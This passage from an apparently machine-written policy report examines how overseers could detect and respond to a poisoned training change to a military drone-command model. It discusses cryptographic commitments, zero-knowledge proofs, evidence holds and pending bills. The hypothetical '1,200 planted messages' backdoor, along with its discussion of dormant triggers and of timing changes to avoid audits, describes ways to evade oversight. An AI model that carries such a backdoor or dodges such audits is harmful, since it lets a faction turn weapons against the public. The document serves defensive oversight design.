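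Such totals prove very little, because the army calculates them itself. A witness could check the number of changes against the number of entries in the log heads, but not how many changes were late or refused.

Totals that cover several secret programmes raise another difficulty, since whoever adds them up would learn each programme's number. Secure multiparty computation is a way for several parties to calculate a result together without showing one another their figures. Suppose three programmes made 12, 7 and 30 changes. Each splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it when only the last two digits count, and sends one share to each of three servers:

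- The programme with 12 changes sends 45, 80 and 87, which add up to 212.
- The programme with 7 changes sends 31, 60 and 16, which add up to 107.
- The programme with 30 changes sends 9, 55 and 66, which add up to 130.

The first server adds its shares and gets 85. The second gets 195 and drops the hundreds to leave 95, and the third gets 169 and keeps 69. These add up to 249, which becomes 49 by the same rule, the sum of 12, 7 and 30. No single server's shares reveal any programme's number, and two dishonest servers could not compute one without the third's shares.

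Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, used this method in a system for American courts, which issue secret orders for electronic surveillance. Each judge would divide a count among the twelve regional appeals courts, and the judges' figures would stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve courts remained honest. In a simulation, the twelve servers added up the figures of 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds. When the judges instead computed the sum directly with one another, 300 of them needed nearly eight minutes. Counting how many judges had exceeded a given number of orders took tens of minutes in large tests. Frankle and colleagues also warn against publishing too often, because readers could match frequent totals to particular cases.

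### Commitments that the programme cannot take back

A commitment is a published value that ties its publisher to one version of a record without revealing the record. The army could make one by hashing the entry for change 417 on the day it was written and giving the hash to people outside the programme. Officials could later move the record into a waived programme and cut off its readers' access, but they could not take back the hash.

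A plain hash is unsafe if an enemy can guess the content. Suppose the army hashes a standard line that gives the theatre, purpose and date of a change. With 50 possible theatres, 200 purposes and 365 dates, there are 3.65 million possible lines. An enemy computing a million hashes a second could try them all in under four seconds and find the line whose hash matches. This works even if the hash function is secure, because the enemy only has to guess the input. A longer entry may be no safer if most of it follows a template that the enemy knows.

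A salt, which is a long random string, prevents this. The army joins the salt to the content before hashing:

commitment = H(content ‖ salt)

Frankle and colleagues use SHA-256 with a 256-bit salt, so an enemy would have to try about 10⁷⁷ salts for each guess at the content. To open the commitment, the army reveals the content and the salt, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that they match the commitment. The army cannot substitute different content.

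Every entry needs its own salt. If the army reused one, identical entries would have identical commitments, and opening one entry would reveal the salt that protects the others from guessing. The entries in the log's tree need salts as well, because a consistency proof sent to a witness sometimes contains the hash of a single entry.

A commitment can't be opened without its salt, so a faction could easily spoil the evidence by destroying the salts. The inspector general could keep a copy of them, which would take up only 32 kilobytes for 1,000 entries. She would have to guard it well, because anyone who stole it could again guess what an entry says and check the guess against its commitment.

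SHA-256 hides the content only as long as nobody finds a flaw in it or builds a vastly more powerful computer. Where a leak could be catastrophic, as in national security, Frankle and colleagues favour commitments that stay hidden from any amount of computing. The Pedersen commitment, for example, is equally consistent with every possible content, so even an unlimited computer could not tell which one the army chose. However, someone with a powerful enough computer could open it to false content. An army might accept that risk because some of its secrets have to last for decades, while most disputes about an entry would arise much sooner.

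Once the army opens a commitment, anyone who holds a copy can confirm that the entry hasn't changed since the commitment was posted. Until then, the holder learns only when the army posted it and how many others it posted. The army can disguise the timing and number of real changes by posting ten commitments every night, using dummies to fill the unused places. On a night with 15 real changes, it would have to hold five back until the next night. Ten commitments take up only 320 bytes of storage, but the dummies also prevent the public from counting the real changes.

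### Auditors inside the programme

Instead of sending the record to Congress, an army could let a few engineers with security clearances examine it in a guarded room, on computers that the programme's staff did not control. The engineers could replay a training run, search its data and test the model, but would have to leave their notes behind. Only this form of partial disclosure could uncover the 1,200 planted messages.

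The auditors would learn a great deal, but outsiders would have to trust their account of it. The programme would want to check any report for secrets before its release, and could use that check to weaken the findings. Both sides should agree in advance on fixed wording, such as "no violation found", "violation found" or "access refused", followed by the commitment to the entry. The auditors could send such a finding to the committees without revealing what the drones do.

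A team of four auditors might cost about a million dollars a year and have to wait several months for clearances. Under the earlier assumption about leaks, four more readers would add about 0.4 per cent to the risk of a leak over ten years. Choosing the auditors is a greater worry, because a faction would try to pick them. GAO or a court could draw them at random from a larger pool of cleared engineers, but the Pentagon would still have to give them access.

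### Proofs about sealed court orders

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that a public value x and a secret w together satisfy some rule. For a commitment, x is the published hash, w is the content and its salt, and the rule is that hashing w gives x. In a sound proof system, proving a false statement is infeasible.

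Frankle and colleagues designed their system for orders that require technology companies to hand over a user's data. Judges usually seal these orders so that suspects do not find out, and often forget to unseal them. One judge, Stephen Smith, had proposed a public cover sheet for each order. The system replaces the paper sheet with a public append-only ledger, which works as follows:

1. The judge issues an order and posts a commitment to it, with at least the date on which its secrecy ends.
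2. The law enforcement agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over and a proof that the order covered this data.

Anyone can check the proofs. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. A request based on a forged order would not match any judge's commitment, so the agency could not produce a valid proof.

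They built three types of proof and tested them on a computer with 16 processor cores:

| What the proof shows | Size of the key needed to check it | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| The poster knows what is in a commitment | 10.6 KB | A few milliseconds |
| Two commitments have the same content | 20.8 KB | A few milliseconds |
| A commitment has the same content as one of 100 others | 1.0 MB | 40 milliseconds |
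| A commitment has the same content as one of 1,000 others | 10.2 MB | 338 milliseconds |

Each proof was 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to produce. Comparing a request with a large group of orders hides which order it relies on, and therefore which judge approved that order and when.

An army could use the same method to prove that the weights in a drone match one of its last 1,000 approved changes without revealing which one. Frankle and colleagues say the software can in principle handle other rules, so the army might also be able to prove that two different officers signed each change.

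Anyone who knew the random numbers used to generate the keys for these proofs could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues therefore want several institutions to generate the keys together, which prevents forgery as long as at least one of them is honest. The log's witnesses could generate the keys for an army.

The design depends on judges logging their orders honestly. In the army, the two approving officers have the judges' role, and they may be the plotters. An agency and a company could also agree to post nothing. Frankle and colleagues expect the trial judge to catch this by checking that the evidence has proper entries in the ledger. A drone's model is not reviewed at a trial, but the loading check could serve the same purpose by rejecting weights that have no entry.

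The researchers tested the calculations on simulated data, so nobody knows how well busy courts would operate the system. They suggest extending it to secret defence spending and to the court that supervises intelligence surveillance. Two of them, Goldwasser and Park, had made a related proposal for secret laws in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*.

### Proving a whole training run

Replay requires the army to show an auditor its data and checkpoints. A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid this disclosure. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves a fine-tuned model came from a public starting model, a committed data set and a declared training program. The system proves each update separately and then combines the proofs into one certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, which anyone can check in less than a fifth of a second.

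The system covers only the training of adapters by a method called LoRA. For a block of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, LoRA at the larger of the two sizes tested trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million, which is 0.4 per cent as many. The researchers also had to replace some of the usual arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, and the models became 2 to 3 per cent worse on a standard measure of how well they predict text.

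Proving one training step of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. Change 417 used about 40 million tokens, or roughly 19,500 such steps. At that speed, one machine would need four to seven days to prove a run that took 35 minutes on 16 chips. A command model with 70 billion parameters might well take longer. An army could accept a week's delay for a planned update, but not for an urgent repair.

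These proofs are far from practical for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 4.9 billion of them, which would take one machine 2,600 to 4,800 years. Thousands of machines could share the work, but the original training also adjusts all the weights, so each step would take much more computation to prove. Xia and colleagues mention two newer systems from 2026: VeriLoRA, which also covers adapters, and zkLLM-PoT, which examines properties of the final checkpoint. They add that such proofs are only as good as the rules encoded in them, so a step the rules leave out could still hide a violation.

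Change 417 would have passed a proof of training, just as it would have passed replay. Akgül and colleagues' method can also enforce quotas, such as a limit on how much data comes from one source. But the 1,200 messages were 3 per cent of the data set, so they would have passed a limit of 5 per cent.

A better rule would be that no example may teach the model to accept an order without confirmation. Under this rule, the engineer could not have produced a valid proof for the planted messages unless he could mark their missing confirmations as present. But once somebody has thought of the rule, a certification office could check the examples against it in minutes with ordinary software. The proof is worth producing only if people outside the programme also need to be sure that the office ran the check.

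### What an uncleared public could learn

Suppose the army used all these methods and a journalist without a clearance looked at the results that autumn. She could confirm that the army posted ten commitments on the night of 17 March, that two different officers signed every logged change, and that the weights reported from each drone matched an approved entry. She could also read a rounded total of changes for the quarter. But she would not know which commitments were dummies, or that one of the real ones belonged to a change to the command model. Change 417 satisfied every rule that the army had to prove it followed, so its part of the ledger would look just like that of a legitimate change.

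The public could therefore detect a breach of procedure, but not a harmful change made by the proper procedure. Anyone could see a failed proof, a missing set of commitments or a finding of "access refused", and a newspaper could report it without revealing a secret. If the auditors found the planted messages, the public might learn that a violation had occurred, but not what the drones would have done.

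Every commitment to a classified entry could carry a date by which the army must open it or explain why it will not, as in the system for court orders. If the army opened the commitment for change 417 in ten years, anyone could then check that the published entry, including the row on run 1, was the one the army committed to in March.

An unacknowledged programme could not publish commitments under its own name, because doing so would reveal that it exists. The Pentagon could combine every programme's commitments in one department-wide log, but the public could not tell if a programme had contributed nothing. In Congress, only eight members and a dozen staff could ask about a waived programme.

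## Preserving evidence and acting on a finding

After the harm in change 417 has been traced to 1,200 planted messages, several hundred drones are still flying with the altered model, other people run the computers that hold the evidence, and the suspects may soon hear of the inquiry.

Suppose a test engineer at the contractor raised the alarm. On 15 June, 88 days after the drones loaded the model, she came across run 1, did not believe that "unstable training" explained 38 accepted orders, and told the inspector general. An inspector has now confirmed the behaviour. Someone has to save the evidence, find every copy of the model, make the drones safe, suspend the people who signed and tell the overseers. Any official who would normally order one of these steps might belong to the faction, so the procedure has to work even if one does.

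### Stopping the deletions

Entries in a witnessed log are hard to alter without leaving a trace, but the files behind them can disappear without any bad intent. Storage systems delete old monitoring output on a schedule, and engineers delete checkpoints to save space. The inspector begins with a hold, an instruction that stops the storage system from deleting certain files. For change 417, the hold should cover the data, prompts, code, weights and checkpoints of both runs, the salts, the job scheduler's records and the log of files that the approvers opened. It should also cover email and the orders that posted the two officers to approval duty.

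She then makes her own copy. If the command model has 70 billion parameters, the five full checkpoints from the final run total about 4.9 terabytes and take about 82 minutes to copy at a gigabyte a second. She hashes each file as it arrives and compares the hash with the recorded one, so she learns on the first day if someone has replaced a file. A second copy goes to GAO. Everyone who hands over or receives the files signs a receipt, because a court will ask who has had them.

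In many organisations, the head or the chief lawyer orders a hold on records. If he belongs to the faction, he can issue it a week late, or word it to cover change 417 and leave out run 1. It would be safer to let any overseer start a hold directly and require two to lift it. A mistaken hold uses little more than disk space, although it should lapse after perhaps 90 days unless someone renews it. The inspector can hide her interest in change 417 by holding everything from January to June. The log has to stay open to new entries during the hold, because the repair must be recorded too.

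A hold also needs legal force. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Representative Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, wrote to top officials and members of President Trump's family, directing them to preserve documents. White House Counsel Will Scharf replied that the Democrats were not yet in the majority and could not compel anyone to comply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January, so for about six weeks only other laws, such as those on federal records, protected the files Garcia wanted.

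### Who held the surviving copy

In November 1986, investigators were uncovering the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Two of those officials, John Poindexter and Oliver North, deleted thousands of messages from the White House email system. The White House Communications Agency, a military unit, had backup tapes, and its staff set some aside instead of reusing them. North later testified that he had believed a deleted message was gone, but investigators recovered many of the messages from these tapes.

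The Secret Service lost most of its agents' text messages from 5 and 6 January 2021, the day before and the day of the attack on the Capitol. Later that month, after House committees had asked the government for records of the attack, it reset the agents' phones as part of a planned change of systems. It relied on each agent to save his own messages beforehand, which left the only copies with the agents whose conduct investigators wanted to examine. The agency denied any malicious intent, and the denial may well be true.

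The defence inspector general faced a similar problem in the December 2025 report on Pete Hegseth's Signal messages. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. The app had deleted some of the messages automatically, so the inspectors relied partly on the transcript that *The Atlantic* had published. The magazine's editor had a copy only because an official had added him to the chat by mistake.

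In both cases where a usable copy survived, it belonged to someone outside the group under investigation, partly by luck. Three cases are too few to estimate how often such copies survive, especially since a deletion that destroyed every copy might never be discovered. Data, prompts and test answers are small files, so an army could easily avoid depending on luck by having its storage system send an encrypted copy every night to an institution outside the chain of command.

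### Finding every copy of the model

The inspector next needs a list of every machine that runs the altered weights, whose hash begins 41d8. She can get most of this list from the loading checks. She also has to look for compressed versions, which have their own hashes, and for later models fine-tuned from these weights, which probably kept the behaviour. She can use the starting hash in each entry to trace one model to the next. She should also look for training data that the altered model wrote, because a later model could pick up the behaviour from it.

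The head of fleet maintenance would normally provide a list of where the machines are. If he is one of the plotters, he may leave out the 12 drones nearest the capital. The inspector can compare his list with the serial numbers in the purchase records and with the loading reports that went directly to her office. A purchased drone that appears in no report may be in a repair shop, in storage or abroad, and someone has to go and look at it.

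Reloading a drone overwrites the best evidence of what it was running. Before the repair begins, the inspector general should remove and keep the drives from a few drones and from any drone whose hash differs from the others.

### Making the drones safe

Change 417 started from the final weights of change 409. The army can therefore go back to those weights, with the prompt and filters in use just before change 417. It would lose almost nothing, since the two models scored almost the same on the standard tests.

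But the platforms reject any model with a lower release number, so returning to the old weights requires a new entry and two new approvals. A faction that controls the approving posts can refuse to sign, and dual control then keeps the harmful model in use. An army should therefore store on each platform a fallback release that has been approved and witnessed in advance, so that a commander can activate it without new signatures. Someone could misuse the fallback to undo a good update, so each activation should alert every overseer.

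Reloading several hundred drones may take days. In the meantime, a small program outside the model can discard any order that arrives without confirmation from the chain of command. This blocks the planted behaviour while the drones keep flying. Adding this filter counts as a training change, so it needs an entry under the rules for urgent patches.

The commander of the drone force decides on these restrictions, because the inspector general should not have the power to ground aircraft. If the commander belongs to the faction, he could call the finding unproven and do nothing, and his superior would then have to overrule him. He could also use the alarm to ground the units he does not control, and a faction might stage a false alarm for this purpose. The faction would gain little from this if the standard response were to enforce confirmation on every drone at once, because loyal units could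 keep working.

If the Secretary and the President are both in the plot, nobody above the commander will overrule him. Congress can publicise the finding and cut off funding, but it can't order drones to land. The last safeguard would be the ground crews, who could refuse to launch them.

Once the commander restricts the drones, the plotters will know that somebody has found the change, so acting quickly conflicts with keeping the discovery secret. Copying the main files takes less than two hours, so the inspector can usually finish before the commander imposes the restriction that same afternoon. If there is any sign that the faction is about to move, the commander should restrict the drones immediately and accept that some evidence may be lost.

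### The people who signed

The entry for change 417 identifies Officer A, Officer B, the engineer, the account that loaded the weights and the officials who gave the two officers their approval duty. A signature shows which key was used but not who used it, so the inspector should check the duty roster and the building's entry records for 17 March, when A's key was used at 16:02 and B's at 16:09. Officer B opened 12 messages and may have been deceived, so for now she is as much a witness as a suspect.

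Both officers should lose the right to approve changes during the inquiry. The administrator of the signing keys can suspend their keys from a chosen log head onwards, which leaves their earlier signatures valid as evidence. If he belongs to the faction, he might help Officer A by logging a claim that someone stole A's key at the start of March. The witnessed log heads would show that he logged the claim only after the alarm, so investigators should give it little credence. He might also suspend honest officers and leave the faction's people in charge of approvals. Each suspension should therefore need a second signature from outside his unit.

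Even good evidence may not lead to punishment. In the Iran-Contra affair, Congress gave North and Poindexter immunity to get them to testify, so prosecutors could not use what they said. Juries convicted both men, but appeals courts overturned the convictions because the broadcast testimony might have influenced witnesses. A committee that wants to question the engineer in public should let prosecutors finish their main interviews first. The files pose less of a problem because a log head from March, before the hearing, proves that the hearing could not have shaped them.

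On 24 December 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people involved in the Iran-Contra affair, including former Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, whose trial was less than two weeks away. Presidents can pardon any federal crime, including those tried by court-martial. If the faction behind change 417 served the President, he or she could pardon its members before trial, and a jury might never see the record even if it convinced the public.

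### Telling overseers without warning the suspects

The inspector should send one short notice to GAO and to the chair and ranking member of each armed services committee at the same time, rather than report up the normal chain. A report up that chain might pass from the contractor to the contracting officer, the programme office and the Secretary, and anyone along the way could delay it or warn a friend. The notice needs to include only the entry number, the latest witnessed log head and the hashes of the files she has saved. Salted hashes reveal nothing about the files' contents, so the notice can usually go out without a long security review.

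Because the notice goes to five offices, no single recipient can suppress it. One of them could still warn the suspects, so the inspector general should secure her copies before sending it. If she belongs to the faction, no one will send the notice, so the test engineer also needs a way to reach a committee directly.

Executive Order 14438, which President Trump signed on 20 November 2026, makes it harder for Congress to follow up discreetly. It requires contractors to tell the White House and their contracting agency immediately about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that either the White House or the agency considers privileged. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) adds that the order covers requests that were already pending, and that agencies must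 consider ending the contracts of contractors that disobey.

If a committee asked the contractor for the files of run 1, the White House and the agency would therefore know before the committee received anything. The procedure the order requires would warn any faction with a member in either place. The committee would find the army's own officers no easier to reach. The Los Angeles Times reports that Scharf told agencies to get White House approval before agreeing to appear before Congress.

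The order does not make all of a contractor's business records privileged or protect a company that defies a subpoena, according to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). A federal appeals court has held that only the president can invoke executive privilege, so a contractor that relied on an agency's opinion would be taking a risk. Training code and data might often fall outside the privilege, but the agency could still object that they are classified. A committee could disguise its interest by sending the same broad request to every company that trains military models.

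House members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that might also help Congress understand a finding. The caucus plans to assess why AI systems malfunction or are compromised, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But it is an informal group without subpoena power, so it would depend on a committee for the files.

### Protecting the test engineer

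The change record could expose the person who reported the problem. Anyone at the contractor who can read the access log, which shows who opened which files, can see that the test engineer looked at run 1 shortly before the inquiry began. The hold should therefore allow only the overseers to read the access log.

Under federal law (section 4701 of Title 10), a defence contractor may not dismiss or demote an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is a violation of law related to a contract, or an abuse of authority. The National Law Review notes that she may report to members of Congress and representatives of committees, among others. She generally has three years to file a complaint with the inspector general, and may later sue for reinstatement and back pay.

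The protection does not apply to elements of the intelligence community, so an engineer who reported a similar change in an intelligence agency's model could not rely on it. An employer may also have a defence if a government official gave it a mandatory order that was within the official's legal authority. No court has decided whether an instruction under the new executive order could count as such an order.

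An employee who reports a finding depends on her manager to keep her job and on a government office to keep her clearance. A plotter in either position can retaliate without mentioning her report, by reorganising her team or raising a question about her finances that takes a year to resolve. Courts would give her little help with the clearance, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a clearance decision.

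An employee who reports a training change can protect herself a little by giving a witness a salted hash of her report on the day she makes it. If her manager later claims that he had already decided to dismiss her, she can prove when she reported the change, and he will need equally well-dated evidence of that decision. A job on GAO's staff during the inquiry would probably help her more than back pay three years later.

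### What the pending bills would require

No American law appears to require a procedure like this for military AI. The most detailed proposal is S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June 2026. It would cover uses it calls high-consequence, including autonomous weapons and AI that supports lethal targeting. Before such a system entered operational use, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that its logging and record retention were good enough for oversight and investigation. The bill does not require the log to be append-only, set a retention period, or require a new approval after each training change.

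S. 4656 would also require contractors to report certain incidents, including poisoning, manipulation or unauthorised alteration of training data, checkpoints, system prompts and filters. Two officers authorised change 417, but planting the messages would probably still count as poisoning or manipulation. The contractor would have 72 hours after discovering this to tell the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Congress might not hear of it until ten days after the discovery. If the contractor described the same problem as a backdoor, which the bill puts in a separate category, it would have seven days to report instead of 72 hours, and Congress might not hear of it for 14 days.

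These deadlines would not help if the contractor's managers were in the plot and reported nothing. The duty also applies only to companies that supply a "frontier" model, and the Secretary decides which models count as frontier. A specialised model that relays orders to drones might not qualify, and a Secretary who belonged to the faction could make sure it did not.

The bill lists the offices that must receive each report:

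- the contracting officer
- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the department's Chief Information Officer
- the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment
- the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center
- the commander of US Cyber Command

All of them answer to the Secretary, who may add others. The inspector general is not on the list or mentioned anywhere else in the bill. The bill also doesn't require anyone to preserve the evidence, sets no deadline for passing a report to these offices, and doesn't require the notice to Congress to name the people who approved the change. The most useful amendment would be a short one requiring contractors to send each report to the inspector general and the Secretary at the same time.

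The House takes a different approach in its version of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL* proposes a permanent Pentagon programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. As drafted in May, the programme would accept protected reports from service members, civilian staff and employees of contractors and subcontractors, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The test engineer could therefore use it without waiting for her employer. The programme's definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses that could lead to unauthorised behaviour, so she could report the planted messages before any drone had acted on them.

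However, the Secretary would choose the official who runs the programme. The draft also protects people who report in good faith only from adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". This seems to protect a company's contract better than an engineer's job, and a hostile official could always give another reason. The news site MeriTalk reported that the bill that the full committee approved in June still included the programme.

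The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee's bill, which largely follows one by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons instead of Gillibrand's, would also require autonomous weapons and military AI to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Such records could show that a drone had obeyed the wrong office, but not who had trained it to. The repository would be more useful for accidents than for sabotage, because a well-hidden change produces no failure to report until the faction uses it.

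Neither chamber's proposal was law at the start of December 2026. The House passed its authorisation bill in July. The motion to take up the Senate's bill was withdrawn on 23 July, BillTrack50 shows. Democrats objected to the level of spending and to the conflict with Iran, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Staff have been working on a compromise since September, and in mid-November the leaders of the two armed services committees hoped to finish one within weeks. Holland & Knight expected no floor action before December. It thought the bill would likely become law eventually, but probably only after negotiators had removed or changed various partisan House provisions. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues reported that lawmakers were still trying to add limits on chip exports to the final text.

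Negotiators could keep or drop the AI incident programme and the repository in these talks. S. 4656 will lapse on 3 January along with every other bill that has not passed, so Gillibrand would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### How long discovery took in 2026

Two AI incidents in 2026, neither involving a training change, give a rough idea of how long detection can take. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. The research organisation METR and others published independent reports on 26 August. The other incident involved access to a Medicare portal on 18 June. The government learned of it on 10 September.

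The table counts the days from the start of each incident and shows the date someone would have discovered change 417 after the same delay. The drones loaded the model on 19 March.

| What happened | Delay | Same delay after change 417 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | 5 days | 24 March |
| OpenAI linked it to its own agents | 9 days | 28 March |
| Independent reports appeared | 46 days | 4 May |
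| The government learned of the Medicare access | 84 days | 11 June |

These delays do not all measure the same thing. The 84 days include any time when someone knew of the access but had not yet told the government, so they measure notification better than detection. For an overseer, though, the date she hears of a change matters more than the date a contractor does.

A harmful training change would probably take longer to find than the Hugging Face intrusion, which had a victim with its own records and good reason to complain. An army can compensate with regular reviews. If an inspector examined every change to order-handling models once a month, a harmful one would wait about 15 days on average for its review. With quarterly reviews, the average wait would be about 45 days. The inspector might still miss the change when she reviewed it.

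In the example, the test engineer raised the alarm after 88 days, during which the drones would have obeyed the wrong office. Copying the files took less than two hours, and restricting the drones took an afternoon. Under S. 4656, Congress might have waited another ten days. A better response procedure could eliminate most of that ten-day wait, but only earlier detection could shorten the first 88 days.

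## Would discovery after the fact deter a faction?

If the faction behind change 417 had used the drones in May, the test engineer's report of 15 June might have gone to an inspector general whom the faction had appointed. Deterrence normally depends on police, prosecutors and courts that can still act after the crime, but a successful coup removes them or brings them under control. A plotter who expects to win therefore has little reason to fear a log that his own allies will review.

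Before a faction can use altered drones to seize power, it must write the training data, run the training, obtain two signatures, load the weights onto several hundred drones and leave them there until the right moment. During that time the existing courts are still sitting, and the faction cannot edit the log unnoticed. If an inspector finds the change before the faction uses it, the army can replace the weights, and the plotters may go on trial without having gained anything. Whether this prospect deters them depends largely on how long the change must stay in place and how good the inspectors are.

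### A model with four numbers

A rough model needs only four quantities:

- p, the chance that someone discovers the change before the faction uses it
- q, the chance that the state still punishes the plotters after a discovery
- L, the cost of the penalty to them
- G, the value of success to them

A plotter who weighs these coolly expects to lose pqL and to gain (1 − p)G. The risk deters him if

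pqL > (1 − p)G, or equivalently p > G / (G + qL).

Nobody has measured any of these for a military AI model, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the plotter fears the penalty as much as he wants the prize, so that L = G. If punishment is certain after a discovery (q = 1), p has to exceed 0.5 to deter him. If he thinks the chance of punishment is only 30 per cent (q = 0.3), perhaps because he has powerful friends, p has to exceed about 0.77.

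Suppose inspectors audit every model that handles orders once a month, and each audit has a 25 per cent chance of finding the change. The chance of discovery after n audits is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is 25 per cent after one month, 58 per cent after three and 82 per cent after six. A plotter who is sure of punishment if discovered should therefore give up any plan that leaves the change in place for three months. A plotter who puts the chance of punishment at 30 per cent should give up a plan that leaves it in place for six.

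### Fast plots and dormant ones

A faction that knows the audit falls on the 1st of each month can load its change on the 2nd, use it on the 29th and face no risk from the audit. Random audit dates remove that certainty but don't help much against a fast plot. With audits just as frequent on average, a change that stays in place for a week has a 6.5 per cent chance of discovery, and one that stays for three days has less than a 3 per cent chance. No realistic penalty would deter a faction at those odds, so only prevention can stop a very fast plot.

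Each audit is less likely to find a behaviour that stays dormant until triggered. The table shows how many monthly audits it takes to reach the required p if each has a 25 per cent chance of finding the change, and if a trigger cuts that chance to 5 per cent. It also includes a plotter who values success at three times the penalty, which may be more realistic when success means control of a country.

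| Value of success | Chance of punishment | p must exceed | Audits needed at 25% each | Audits needed at 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the penalty | 100% | 50% | 3 | 14 |
| Equal to the penalty | 30% | 77% | 6 | 29 |
| Three times the penalty | 100% | 75% | 5 | 28 |
| Three times the penalty | 30% | 91% | 9 | 47 |

These figures are too optimistic in treating each audit as an independent chance of detection. An inspector who misses a backdoor in April because she doesn't know the trigger will probably miss it in May for the same reason. Suppose her methods could never find half of all harmful changes and had a 50 per cent chance each month of finding the others. The first audit would still have a 25 per cent chance overall, but six audits would raise p to only 49 per cent instead of 82, and no number of audits would raise it above 50. She would do better to try a different method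 each month.

Waiting also carries a risk for the faction, because its logged data can still be searched later. A plotter who plans to act in a crisis, such as a disputed election, may not know how many years his change will have to stay hidden while search tools improve.

Fear of discovery can also hurry a plot that has already begun. Once the weights are in the drones, a plotter who hears that an inspector has asked for the files may decide that acting immediately is safer than waiting to be arrested. In Turkey in July 2016, plotters reportedly brought their coup forward by several hours after the intelligence service received a warning. The coup failed, which suggests that rushing may weaken an attempt, but it may weaken a drone plot less, because several hundred drones need less preparation than several thousand soldiers.

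### A company that cheats its client

The model has a close relative in the literature on auditing. Xia and colleagues, whose method replays randomly chosen steps of an outsourced training run, calculate in an appendix when cheating stops paying. In their model a company gains G only if the audit misses the cheating and otherwise loses Λ, a penalty that the client can enforce. With P as the chance of detection, cheating has a negative expected value if

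Λ/G > (1 − P)/P.

This is the same condition with q = 1. An auditor who checks ten of 200 steps has a 5 per cent chance of catching a single invalid step, so the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain. If there are five invalid steps, it has to be more than 3.38 times the gain, and if there are ten, more than 1.45 times.

Xia and colleagues say they assume enforceable penalties and a company that is indifferent to risk, and that they did not measure deterrence. The assumption about penalties is reasonable for a company that cuts corners to save computing time, because its client can hold a deposit and keep it if the company fails the audit. But nobody can require a deposit from someone plotting a coup. If the plotter thinks the chance of punishment is 30 per cent, the three ratios rise to about 63, 11 and 4.8.

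The chance of detection, p, also differs. Change 417 passes every replay, so its p depends on how well inspectors search the data and test the model, and nobody can calculate it by counting steps.

### Evidence from ordinary crime

Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from reviews of criminological research that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. One study he discusses compared Californians with two "strikes", who faced 25 years or more in prison for a third, with similar offenders who had one. Those with two strikes had about 20 per cent fewer arrests, a modest effect for such a long sentence. A study in Florida found no clear drop in offending at 18, when young people start to face adult sentences. By contrast, in an experiment with people who owed court fines, the near-certain prospect of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive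 to pay.

The model supports the same conclusion. For a plotter with p at 25 per cent, q at 30 per cent and L = G, the expected loss is 0.075G and the expected gain is 0.75G. Doubling the penalty raises the loss to 0.15G and doesn't change the gain. Doubling p raises the loss by the same amount and also cuts the gain to 0.5G. Neither change would deter him here, since his expected gain would still exceed his expected loss, but a legislature that wants to deter factions would do better to pay for more inspectors than to lengthen sentences.

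Nagin breaks the certainty of punishment into a series of chances, such as that of arrest and then of conviction, and sees no reason why they should deter equally. Arrest alone can bring censure from friends and family and end a career, whatever the court decides. If these losses amount to a fifth of L regardless of q, the plotter who puts the chance of punishment at 30 per cent is deterred by a 67 per cent chance of discovery instead of 77, or after four audits instead of six. Even a plotter certain of a pardon would be deterred at 83 per cent. Coup plotters may not suffer these losses in the usual way, though, because their supporters might call them patriots.

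It seems less clear that the speed of punishment matters. Tyler (2024) ranks speed behind likelihood and ahead of severity, while Nagin thinks the effect of speed is ambiguous even in theory.

Deterrence also works only through what the plotter believes. Nagin cites a survey in which young men who reached adulthood thought their risk of jail for car theft had risen by 5.2 percentage points, with no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing. A secret audit programme could still catch a faction but could hardly deter one, so an army should publish how often it audits its order-handling models and how many planted test changes its inspectors find, while keeping the dates and methods secret.

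All this evidence comes from fines, guns and car theft. People who plan to seize a state are few, may be unusually willing to take risks, and, if they succeed, could abolish the courts that would try them.

### Coups as a problem of coordination

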